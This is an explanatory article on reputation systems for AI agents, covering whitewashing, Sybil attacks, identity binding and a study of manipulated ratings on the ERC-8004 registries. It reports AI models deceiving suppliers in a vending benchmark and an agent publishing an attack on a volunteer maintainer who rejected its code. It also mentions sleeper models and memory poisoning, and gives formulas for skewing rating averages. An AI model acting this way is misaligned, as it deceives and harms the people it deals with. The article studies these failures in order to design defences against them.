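# Reputation systems for AI agents: how they penalise new agents and what they do against deception

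## What a reputation system for AI agents is and what it has to do

A reputation system stores evidence of how its members have behaved, and others use that evidence to decide whether to deal with them. Online marketplaces have run such systems for people since the 1990s. In newer systems, the members are AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, sell, post or do other tasks for someone with little human supervision. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who may have to answer for what it does.

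### Three unknown sellers

Suppose a small importer uses an agent to buy services online, and the agent needs a 30-page supply contract translated from Korean by tomorrow. Three seller agents offer to do it, and the importer's agent has dealt with none of them. Alder has finished 200 jobs, 190 rated good and 10 rated bad, and charges $40. Beech has finished 12 jobs, all rated good, and charges $36. Cedar registered yesterday, has no ratings and charges $30. Cedar may belong to an honest new business that is pricing low to win its first customers, or to someone who sold worthless translations last week under another name.

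The importer is the buying agent's principal. Each seller agent also has a principal, which might be a translation company or one person. The raters are the past customers who left ratings, and many of them may be agents. The system operator stores the ratings and sets the rules. The operator can be a marketplace company or a group of developers who put the rules into programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly.

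Several steps connect Alder's conduct to the importer's decision. Alder delivers a translation. A customer, or a piece of software, observes part of what happened and records it as a rating, a payment or a test result. The stored evidence is Alder's track record. The operator, or the buyer's own software, uses it to compute a reputation score, a number that the buying agent uses to decide whether to deal with Alder and on what terms. Information can be lost at each step. For example, a customer who reads no Korean may rate a fluent but wrong translation as good, and no formula applied afterwards will correct that error.

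The decision can fall between yes and no. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority, where agents with little trust face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little interference. The importer's agent could give Cedar two pages to translate and check the result.

### Informing and disciplining

Alder's score helps buyers decide whether to hire Alder, because past work is some guide to future work. It also gives Alder a reason to do good work, because a bad job today puts later business at risk.

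A bad rating deters cheating when the agent would lose more profit on later jobs than it would gain by cheating. Suppose Alder makes a profit of $5 on an honest job, after paying a human proofreader, and would make $39 by sending back thirty pages of filler. Cheating then brings in an extra $34. If Alder loses seven later jobs because of the bad rating, it loses 7 × $5 = $35, so cheating leaves it $1 worse off.

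A reputation system can give accurate information about agents without deterring them from cheating. Alder's record was accurate up to the day it cheated. But if Alder's principal can register a new agent for free and soon win as much work with it, the loss from cheating shrinks from seven jobs to perhaps one or two, and the $34 is worth taking. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets for AI agents, builds on older work showing that reputation is a weaker deterrent when identities are cheap to replace. It identifies conditions under which reputation alone is not enough, and shows how financial penalties can change an agent's incentives. The problem is worse for software than for people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents' identities are transient, and that nobody can deter an agent with dismissal or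 legal liability. Any discipline has to reach the principal, or work through the way the principal has built the agent.

A marketplace can also discourage fraud without helping buyers choose a capable seller. It could take a large deposit from every seller, confiscate it after any proven fraud, and publish only whether a seller is in good standing. All three sellers would then have a strong reason to be honest, but the importer's agent still couldn't find out which of them is good at contracts.

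An accurate record of past work does not guarantee a useful forecast either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Beech's twelve perfect jobs, for example, may all have been restaurant menus. A score can also be impossible to manipulate and still be useless. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for rating services from payment histories, gives the example of a rating that never varies. It therefore judges a rating method by how well the method predicts which provider a buyer will choose next and by how much an attacker must spend to distort the ratings. The first measure captures buyers' choices, which are only a rough stand-in for service quality.

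### What counts as misconduct

A clumsy translation is poor work. Other conduct is wrong however good the work is, and a system for agents needs rules for it.

Under the non-deception norm, an agent does not create false beliefs in those it deals with, either by false statements or by misleading omissions. Three current models broke this norm by deceiving their suppliers in the test reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model received $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. Claude Opus 5.5 made false statements, inventing price histories and misleading suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Grok 4.7 deceived by omission, following a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments so that the supplier went on believing it had sent the right quantity.

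Under the proportionality norm, an agent should take no more, and respond to others no more strongly, than the occasion warrants. In the same tests, GPT-6 Sol took more than its deals entitled it to by keeping goods it had not paid for. In a well-known case from February 2026, an agent responded too strongly after proposing a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, closed the proposal. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and the volunteers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh and, as Willison (2026) recounts, posted a link to it in reply to the closure. A proportionate response would have been to ask for reconsideration rather than publicly attack a volunteer's character.

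Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, left open whether a human had told the agent to retaliate. Nobody had claimed the agent at the time, though its operator came forward later. Shambaugh thought the answer changed little, since the agent was willing to retaliate either way. That is right for anyone deciding whether to deal with this agent, but for anyone deciding whom to punish, it matters a good deal whether the principal ordered the attack or merely failed to supervise. The episode also shows that an agent can damage other people's reputations, since about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

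The system's own penalties must also be proportionate to the gravity of the breach, its repetition and the strength of the evidence. The operator, not the agents, is responsible for this. If one customer accuses Alder of charging twice for the same job but offers no proof, permanent expulsion would be disproportionate, even though double charging would break both norms. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which tests ways for groups of agents to report and remove bad actors, uses a milder penalty for false reports. The reporter keeps its place, but its later reports carry less weight.

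### New names, false names and empty records

The hard part of the importer's problem is that Cedar has no track record. Cedar is a newcomer, an agent whose identity has little or no track record. A newcomer may be a new agent or an old one under a new name. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If Cedar's principal ran last week's fraud, Cedar is an example of whitewashing.

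In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities to gain influence, for example to rate itself. Beech's twelve satisfied customers could all be accounts that its principal controls. The payments would then only have moved between the principal's own accounts, so the whole record might have cost a few transaction fees.

The cold start problem is that an agent without a record is not chosen, so it cannot earn one. If the importer's agent passes over Cedar, and every other buyer's agent does the same, Cedar will still have no record next month.

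Remedies for one of these problems tend to make another worse. Buyers who distrust every newcomer discourage whitewashing, because a returning cheat has to start again at the bottom. Cedar has to start there too, even if it is honest. A newcomer's dues are the worse terms it has to accept before others treat it as established, and honest newcomers bear them so that the system can deter cheats.

### From eBay to open agent networks

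These difficulties are older than language models. *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* (Zacharia and Maes, 2000) described the rating systems of the first auction sites. On eBay, a seller received +1, 0 or −1 for each auction, and the site added up the ratings from the last six months. OnSale averaged all of a seller's ratings. The two rules would rank Alder and Beech in opposite orders. On eBay, if all the jobs fell within the last six months, Alder would score 190 − 10 = 180 and Beech would score 12. On OnSale, Beech would rank higher because all its ratings are good, while Alder's are mixed. Cedar would have a score of zero on eBay and no score on OnSale.

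Software agents were part of this early history. In Kasbah, a research marketplace of the mid-1990s that Maes helped design, a person selling a book or a CD created an agent, gave it a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and sent it to bargain with other people's agents. The reputations that guided the bargaining belonged to the people who created the agents. Zacharia and Maes opened their paper with a 1997 remark about account numbers: "at the root of that account number is always a human identity."

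Even so, a user with bad ratings could leave the sites and come back under another name. OnSale asked bidders for a credit card number, but this did not prevent the problem because one person can hold several cards. Zacharia and Maes concluded that newcomers got worse deals than equally trustworthy long-standing members, and that some worthwhile deals never took place.

Some online forums now require no human identity. In August 2026, Rheingold (2026) shared the welcome text of 1F916, a public forum for AI agents that has no logins or accounts and where "the key is the citizen". A key is a secret number that software uses to sign its messages, and a program can generate a new one with almost no effort.

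The importance of reputation depends on who governs the environment where agents interact. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's industry department, distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared frameworks that several organisations have agreed on, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents can inspect them or switch them off, so it has little need for reputation scores. In an open environment, distrust is the default, and an unfamiliar agent's track record may be the only evidence a buyer has. Most of the businesses they consulted were still far from using agents in open environments in mid-2026. These businesses rarely connected agents to one another and kept customer-facing agents on a narrow script.

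Open payment networks have moved faster. The x402 protocol builds payment into an ordinary web request. The server answers with a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed payment. Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66.1 million such payments from March 23 to August 26, 2026, made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. Anyone can list a service on x402 under any description, and it is hardly worth paying an arbitrator, let alone a lawyer, to settle a dispute over a one-cent purchase.

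Many of those buyers are probably not agents, however. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined x402 payments since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. The rest looked more like scripts that repeatedly buy the same thing at the same price. Hodge concedes that an agent with a single purpose would look like that too, so the agents' true share may be higher.

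Public registries can store agents' identities and track records. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries on the Ethereum blockchain, has been live since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes its three registries: one for identities, one for ratings, and one through which an agent can request independent verification of its work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that manipulation of ratings was widespread, so the registries are not yet a safe guide to which agents to trust.

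Agents also meet on social platforms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where only AI agents post. False statements there can do harm even when no money changes hands.

In ordinary online shops, the buyer is often the unknown party. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent within 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged more than $200. Birch asks merchants how they will know who placed the next order. A shop may want a record of the buying agent as much as the importer wants one of Alder.

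### The choices a builder faces

Someone who sets out to build a reputation system for such places meets the decisions in roughly this order.

1. Whose record is it? Alder's 200 jobs could count for the name, for the program behind the name or for the company that runs it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, warn that older reputation systems assume stable identities and do not deal with the replacement of an agent's code. After such a change, Alder's ratings would describe software that no longer runs.
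2. What counts as evidence? Ratings are cheap, but customers may not bother to leave them. Payments show that someone bought, and not whether the translation was any good. Checking the work itself can cost more than the work.
3. How does the evidence become a score? The builder has to weigh Alder's long, slightly blemished record against Beech's short and perfect one, and decide whether menus and contracts belong in the same number.
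4. How does the system keep fake customers from producing real scores?
5. What happens to Cedar? Zacharia and Maes wanted no score ever to fall below a beginner's, since anyone below that line would gain by starting again. But then a buyer cannot tell beginners from returning cheats, and treats both badly. They saw two ways out: an end to anonymity, or a fee for a better starting score.
6. What does a breach cost, and who establishes that it took place? The penalty has to take away the profit from deception, even for an agent that spent 200 honest jobs building up the trust it then abuses. It also has to spare an agent whose only accuser is a competitor.

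## Deciding whose record it is

An operator can attach Alder's 200 ratings to the agent's name and signing key, to its software, or to the company behind it. This choice determines what happens to the record when somebody updates, copies or sells the agent.

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) divide an agent's software into six parts that an operator can replace separately: the language model's weights, the code that runs its steps, an external memory, the prompts, the permitted tools and the context of the current run. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a configured agent, with its prompt and tool permissions, may last for one session or one task.

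*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agent remains the same agent when its model is replaced, as long as its identity, memory and code carry over. That suits the owner of a personal assistant, who wants an unfinished errand to continue after an upgrade. It is less useful to the importer, because if Alder's new model is worse at Korean, the old model's memories will not help with the contract.

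### What each choice preserves

| | Record on the key or account | Record on the software | Record on the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Survives, but describes the old model | Starts again, or carries over in part | Survives |
| Changed prompt | Survives, and buyers may not notice the change | Starts again, if the operator counts prompts as software | Survives |
| Copy run by someone else | The copy needs a new key and has no record | The copy has the full record | The copy has the record of whoever runs it |
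| Sale | Goes to the buyer | Goes to the buyer, until the buyer changes the software | Stays with the seller |
| Who feels a penalty | The holder of the key, until they drop it | Everyone who runs that version | The person or company, through all its agents |

Keys are popular because any program can quickly check a signature made with one. But the ratings stay with the key even when the agent using it changes in ways that affect its behaviour.

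A record on the software gives a better forecast, but the operator must decide how large a change should restart it. If a one-line fix to Alder's date format erased 200 ratings, its principal would stop making small fixes. But the principal could rewrite the prompt to skip the proofreading and keep the score if only a new model restarted the record. Rating the model alone would be coarser still. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on three model families, so a careful translator and a fraudster could easily share a score.

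If a reputation system keeps its record on the principal, the person or company an agent acts for, the penalty for bad conduct falls on whoever profits from it. But this record predicts an agent's performance less well than a record on the agent itself, since a company with a good translation agent may have a poor bookkeeping agent.

Informing buyers and disciplining sellers require different records. A builder can keep both by storing the key, the software version and the principal with each rating. The buyer's software then gives most weight to ratings of the current version, and the penalties go to the principal. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for roughly this kind of identity, one that links the operator, the service address, the software version, the authority to spend, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.

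### The case that agents cannot carry a reputation

Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation systems can work if the reputation is supposed to belong to the agent. They describe reputation as a loop in which conduct shapes the record, the record shapes future work, and future work shapes conduct. The loop needs someone who persists, behaves consistently, meets others repeatedly and remembers. Others must be able to observe that person's conduct and learn from any punishment. Losing a reputation must hurt that person, and a new identity must be hard to obtain. In people, all of this depends on the body, which nobody can copy or leave behind.

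A language-model agent has no such anchor. The paper compares it to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has several discontinuous selves in one body. A credit score would be attached to that person's name, but a different self might go to the bank each time. Courts have never settled how to hold such a person responsible, and agents don't even have a shared body. The paper then considers four properties that reputation is meant to secure.

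**Identifiability.** Current schemes identify an agent by a label, such as a wallet address or a registered name, and don't check the configuration behind it. An earlier proposal likened agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that modifying an airframe requires recertification and leaves physical traces, whereas an operator can swap a prompt silently. They describe three ways to launder a reputation. Alder's principal could put a cheaper model behind the same name or whitewash a damaged name. An outsider could also clone a trusted agent by querying it many times, alter the clone, and profit from its resemblance to the original.

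An agent's record may not predict its behaviour, even if its principal changes nothing. Providers update hosted models without notice, and models drift from their assigned character in long conversations. Researchers have trained "sleeper" models that behave well until a trigger appears, and safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A score based on such a model's good behaviour would be systematically misleading, which is worse than imprecise.

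An agent can therefore have a high score without being trustworthy, yet buyers still rely on the score. They give highly rated agents more consequential work, so they lose more when one fails. Blame also shifts from the operator, whom a regulator could hold to account, to a score that nobody is responsible for.

**Rehabilitability.** A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from a penalty. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent expresses remorse and promises to do better, but both are lost when the context resets, so punishment neither deters nor reforms it. Retribution fails if the agent cannot suffer, and removing the offender fails because the same configuration can restart within seconds. An attacker can also corrupt an agent with a good record. In one experiment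 they cite, ordinary queries alone planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate.

They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that operators should constrain and monitor them in real time instead.

The first step is the strongest, and others have found the same gap. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identity, earns a high reputation and then secretly swaps the model. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the language model was not part of an agent's signature.

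The second step does not fully support the conclusion. A forecast only requires the past to be some guide to the future, and diners use restaurant reviews even though chefs leave. Hu and colleagues also want to tie each identity cryptographically to its configuration and reset the reputation when the configuration changes, which makes sense only if the record of an unchanged configuration is worth something. They also concede that reputation worked in a simulation whose agents had persistent identities, stable configurations and no adversaries. Their argument is therefore against reputation scores on open networks where nobody checks which system is using an identity.

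### Can the principal carry the penalty?

Contrary to the fourth step, the agent itself doesn't have to feel the penalty. In the earlier example, cheating gained Alder $34 and cost it $35 in lost business. The company lost the money whether or not the software could suffer or remember. The company can learn from the loss and rewrite the prompt, change the model or hire a second proofreader.

Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators and which they call Level 1. At Level 2, agents hire other agents in long chains, and the human at the top takes the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. At Level 3, agents have no principal, for example because another agent launched them or because someone abandoned them without switching them off. Hu and colleagues believe the web is moving towards Levels 2 and 3, and they point to blockchain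 agents that already control their own wallets.

Level 2 is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Suppose Alder passes the Korean contract to a cheaper agent, which returns filler. Alder's principal chose to subcontract and took the fee, so holding the principal responsible for the failure gives it a reason to choose better next time, as it would a building contractor. The penalty is unfair, and does little to improve later choices, when the principal could not have foreseen the failure or guarded against it.

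Level 3 is a gap because the agent has no principal to penalise. A buyer can still refuse to deal with such an agent or ask for a deposit first. The whole argument depends on how much trade these agents will do, which is an open question.

Hu and colleagues also address the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They answer that the people behind a company bear the consequences of its conduct: shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. A principal can bear the consequences of an agent's conduct in the same way. The paper also discusses a proposal for "algorithmic corporations", run by AI systems but owned by humans, which could hold property and go to court. Hu and colleagues object that this restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable, but an importer who wants $40 back needs only someone who is liable for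 it.

So the principal can bear the penalty if the record can be traced to the principal and the principal cannot easily discard it. Open registries meet neither condition.

### Protocol identity and economic identity

*Tempting the Agent* distinguishes protocol identity, a lasting identifier in a technical system, from economic identity, which is tied to whoever gains and loses by the agent's conduct. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. A conventional marketplace can establish some economic identity by asking for business documents or a verified bank card, so that a cheat risks exclusion or a lawsuit as well as a bad rating.

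Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, registering an agent creates a token, a unique entry on the blockchain. Whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, which the owner can change. Customers' ratings attach to the token's number, so the number and its ratings stay the same even if the owner, software and description all change. The standard warns that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

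Transferable identities were a later choice. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) defined an agent as a web domain plus a blockchain address. It mentioned ownership and transfer through tokens only in a list of possible future directions.

An account can also hold an agent's token without running the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 in a shared contract. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) traced 746 sampled identities to 605 distinct wallets, so some wallets act for several agents. None of these counts shows how many people or companies are involved.

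### Selling a good name

Suppose Alder's principal wants to retire and offers the token for sale. An honest translator expects the name to bring in 50 jobs that a new name would not get. At $5 profit a job, the name is worth 50 × $5 = $250 to that bidder. A second bidder plans to send every customer filler, at $39 profit a job. Buyers' agents in this market avoid sellers with less than 90% good ratings, and Alder has 190 out of 200, or 95%. Eleven bad ratings would leave it at 190/211, just above 90%, and a twelfth would push it below. The cheat can therefore make 12 × $39 = $468 before buyers' agents start avoiding the name, and so can outbid the honest translator. The later bad ratings don't affect Alder's old principal, who has already been paid.

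*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models this trade among firms whose only asset is their name, with customers who cannot see when a name changes hands. In the model, a market for names always arises, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The intuition is that if customers believed only good firms bought good names, they would pay well for anything sold under one, so bad firms would want one too.

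However, being able to sell a name gives an owner who is about to leave the market a reason to keep up standards, when they would otherwise have little. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) found that young and old owners have equally strong incentives when names can be sold, but that more able owners still cannot outbid less able ones for good names. A good name may therefore be an unreliable sign of its owner's ability.

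Filipovich (2000), by contrast, examined several model economies in which trade in names brought no improvement and could make outcomes worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that such trade delays part of the reward for good work until the owner retires and sells, which discourages people from entering the market. That need not be a loss where entry is cheap, because they find that too many people typically enter such markets. For agents, the lost information looks like the bigger problem. In these models, owners work for years and then retire, whereas a token can change hands in minutes and a cheat can buy another one the next week.

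The obvious remedy is to make sales visible. ERC-8004 partly does this, since a transfer of the token is public and clears the agent's registered payout address. A customer's software could detect the transfer and discount the older ratings. But in Tadelis's incentive model, overall welfare can fall when customers observe the sale. If they discount a name as soon as it is sold, a retiring owner gets less for it and so has less reason to stay careful.

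A seller can also avoid disclosure by handing over the private key without transferring the token. The blockchain then shows no transfer, so customers cannot see that the owner has changed, as in Tadelis's original case. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes blocking transfers so that nobody can sell a reputation to a successor who did not earn it. This would end open trading, but owners could still sell privately by handing over the key. Another draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, instead ties an agent's identity to another token, such as a collectible character, so that whoever buys the character also gets the identity. This is convenient for collectors, but it also gives them a track record that someone else earned.

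Checking the software does not catch every harmful sale of an agent. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier that buys the agent a company uses to compare suppliers. The supplier keeps the same software and web domain but nudges the agent to recommend its products. The change of owner may be the only warning the company gets.

### Binding an agent to its principal

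Several designs try to join the name, the software and the principal so that none can change unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues propose an identifier of this form:

ID = H(program ‖ H(configuration) ‖ user identity ‖ salt)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all, and ‖ means "joined to". The program is represented by a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the code without revealing it. The configuration can cover the model's weights, the prompt, the tool permissions and a safety policy. The user identity comes from a check of the principal's real identity that is designed to keep personal details private, and the salt is a random number. When the principal updates the agent, the system hashes together the old fingerprint, a digest of the change and the principal's signature. An auditor can then follow the chain of versions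 and see who signed each one.

The agent must prove at startup that it has loaded the registered code. While it works, it keeps a log and periodically produces evidence that its outputs came from the registered configuration. A dispute can require a stronger proof about a particular job. In a prototype, producing a proof took about 39 to 48 seconds and checking it took 67 to 75 milliseconds. With 16 kilobytes of data in the final step, producing a proof took about three minutes. That is too long to wait for a one-cent purchase, so the design allows proofs to be batched or produced on demand.

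A principal that rents its model from a provider cannot fingerprint weights it never sees. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, offer no cryptographic guarantee of what is actually running, according to *AI Identity*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers signal material changes to a model and that the companies deploying agents then renew the agents' credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* relies less on credential issuers, since a compromised issuer could approve a swapped model. It adds a behavioural fingerprint, which compares what the agent does with what the declared model should do. Hu and colleagues expect cheats to adapt to such tests.

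"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients. ERC-8226, a draft standard announced in the *ERC-8004* discussion, would let a verified principal give an agent authority with a time limit and a spending cap. Tokens covered by the scheme would check that authority before each transfer. These schemes are only as reliable as the identity check underneath. A fraudster can register a shell company, use it until it is no longer trusted, and then register another, although that costs more than generating a key.

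Governments have begun to ask for something similar. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called in August for a common identity system that would include AI agents, in effect a digital birth certificate. Pilots were due in the fall. The plan covers access to government systems, where an agency can refuse unregistered agents, but an open market has no central body that can do this.

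Companies are offering ways to identify agents. In one article, Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, promotes the Agent Name Service, an open standard to which GoDaddy contributed. It would extend the internet's domain name system to agents. Sine writes that it lets any business verify who operates an agent and whether the agent's owner or software has changed. The article offers no test results, and GoDaddy earns its money from domain names. Sine's warning that agents could end up locked into private platforms is reasonable, but it also favours the Agent Name Service.

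Binding reduces the importer's privacy. If its agent shows the same verified identifier with every purchase, sellers can combine their records, and on a public ledger a competitor may learn when the firm is having Korean contracts translated. Hashing the importer's name does not prevent this, because a constant hash links the purchases just as well. Someone must also be able to connect the hash to the firm in order to penalise it, and they could leak that information. A log of everything the agent does also reveals the importer's business, although Hu and colleagues play down the worry about monitoring on the ground that agents have no privacy interests of the relevant kind.

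Verification also restricts access. An honest developer whose identity papers the verifier does not accept cannot enter at all, however good the agent is, and a forum like 1F916, where a key is enough, would have to turn its members away. A market could compromise by following ERC-8004's principle that security should rise with the value at risk. It could accept a bare key for purchases of a few cents and require a verified principal for a $40 contract. A third party could hold the principal's name and release it only after a proven breach.

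## Collecting evidence of past conduct

Once an operator has decided whose record to keep, it needs evidence for that record. When Alder delivers a translation, the operator can collect a rating from the customer, a record of the payment, the result of a check on the work, or a statement from an outside party that has examined Alder.

A rating can cover anything the customer noticed, from a late delivery to a mistranslated clause, but anyone with an account can invent one.

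Every sale leaves a payment record, and a customer who returns was probably satisfied. But Aspern, a company that sells data on the finances of AI agents, had counted 97,593 paying addresses by the start of December 2026, and 62,943 of them had paid only once. A one-time buyer may have been unhappy, or may have needed only one job, such as a translation. Because a principal can also pay its own agent, computing ratings from payments requires checking who paid whom across the whole network.

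Software can check some work automatically, for example by running a program's tests. The simplest check is whether a service responds. On November 30, 2026, Aspern contacted 2,088 hosts that agents had listed, and 279 returned a successful response. Checking a translation of a Korean contract is harder because it takes a second translator. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a system through which agents hire one another, builds checking into the sale. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the client pays into a shared escrow account, the provider does the job, and an evaluator may examine the result. The escrow then pays the provider or refunds the client, and either outcome leaves a public record.

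An attestation is a statement by a third party that has examined the agent. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard way to verify agents registered under ERC-8004, with checks on an agent's tokens, media content, blockchain code, web application and wallet. These checks could show the importer that Alder's website is secure, but not that Alder's Korean is good. ERC-8004's Validation Registry is meant for checking the work itself, for instance by running a job again. However, under ERC-8004 the agent's owner requests the check and names the validator, so a dishonest owner could pick a lenient one and submit only the agent's best work.

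| Evidence | Cost | Coverage | How to forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rating | A few cents or less to record, plus the customer's time | Anything the customer noticed, if the customer bothers to report it | Open a new account |
| Payment record | Almost nothing | Every sale on that payment system, but not the quality of the work | Buy from oneself and lose only the fees |
| Checked outcome | From almost nothing to the price of the job | Jobs with a result that someone can check | Corrupt the checker, or stage an easy job |
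| Third-party attestation | The examiner's fee | Whatever the examiner looked at, on that day | Choose a lenient examiner |

### The ratings collected under ERC-8004

Most open registries have begun with ratings because they are the easiest evidence to collect. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is the fullest study of what such a registry contains. The researchers downloaded every event from ERC-8004's Identity and Reputation Registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to May 13. They also collected the files the entries linked to, the transaction fees and the related x402 payments. They left out the Validation Registry because they found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

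| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
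| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

ERC-8004 leaves scoring to others. Its contract can return a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers the caller selects, and its designers expect independent services to judge the reviewers and do anything more complex. The researchers asked whether the stored ratings could already support a trustworthy score, and set four conditions:

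1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A minority of raters cannot move the score as far as they like.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction between the rater and the agent.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The ratings failed on all four. The test is demanding, since the registry was never claimed to provide finished scores, but any service that computes scores from these ratings will reproduce their faults.

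### Values on different scales

The contract accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, and raters can label it as they like. They have used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenue. Suppose a customer gives Alder 95 out of 100, a monitoring service enters 1 to show that Alder's server is reachable, and a third account enters $1,500 of revenue. The mean is (95 + 1 + 1,500) / 3 = 532, which is meaningless because the three numbers measure different things.

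Averaging only the ratings that share a label doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some raters were probably scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" were 0 and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" were 1, so neither set of ratings can be used to tell good agents from bad ones.

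The researchers recommend a public list that sets a unit and a range for each label, which the contract would enforce. An earlier draft of Ethereum's standard required every score to be between 0 and 100. The deployed version dropped that limit, so developers can record delays and revenue as well as opinions, but buyers no longer have a rating they can compare.

### How to move a mean

When the contract accepts almost any number, a single rating can move a mean to any value. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, and an attacker wants the mean to be τ, the attacker submits

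v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If Alder has 200 ratings that average 95, they add up to 19,000, so a single rating of −19,000 brings its average score to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have done the same.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of v_max, such as 100, stops this attack, but an attacker can still submit many top ratings. The number needed to raise the mean from m to τ is

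k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up.

An agent with two ratings averaging 80 needs two more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, since (160 + 200) / 4 = 90. Most agents have so few ratings that reaching 90 is easy. Among ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needed one extra rating of 100 to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

A long record gives more protection against false praise than against false complaints. An agent with 200 ratings averaging 90 needs 200 more ratings of 100 to reach 95, but 12 ratings of 0 would pull an agent with 200 ratings averaging 95 below 90 (19,000 / 212 = 89.6). On Base, a competitor could buy those 12 ratings for about three cents.

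The study recommends a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme ratings) and a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median is much harder to move because an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control it. But matching Alder's 200 ratings would still cost only $0.54 (200 × $0.0027). A better average helps little while false ratings are this cheap and nobody can tell them apart from real ones.

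### Ratings without purchases

A rater can attach a file with proof of payment or a reference to the task, but the contract doesn't require or check the file. No more than 0.6% of ratings on any chain included proof of payment, and no more than 1.2% included a task reference.

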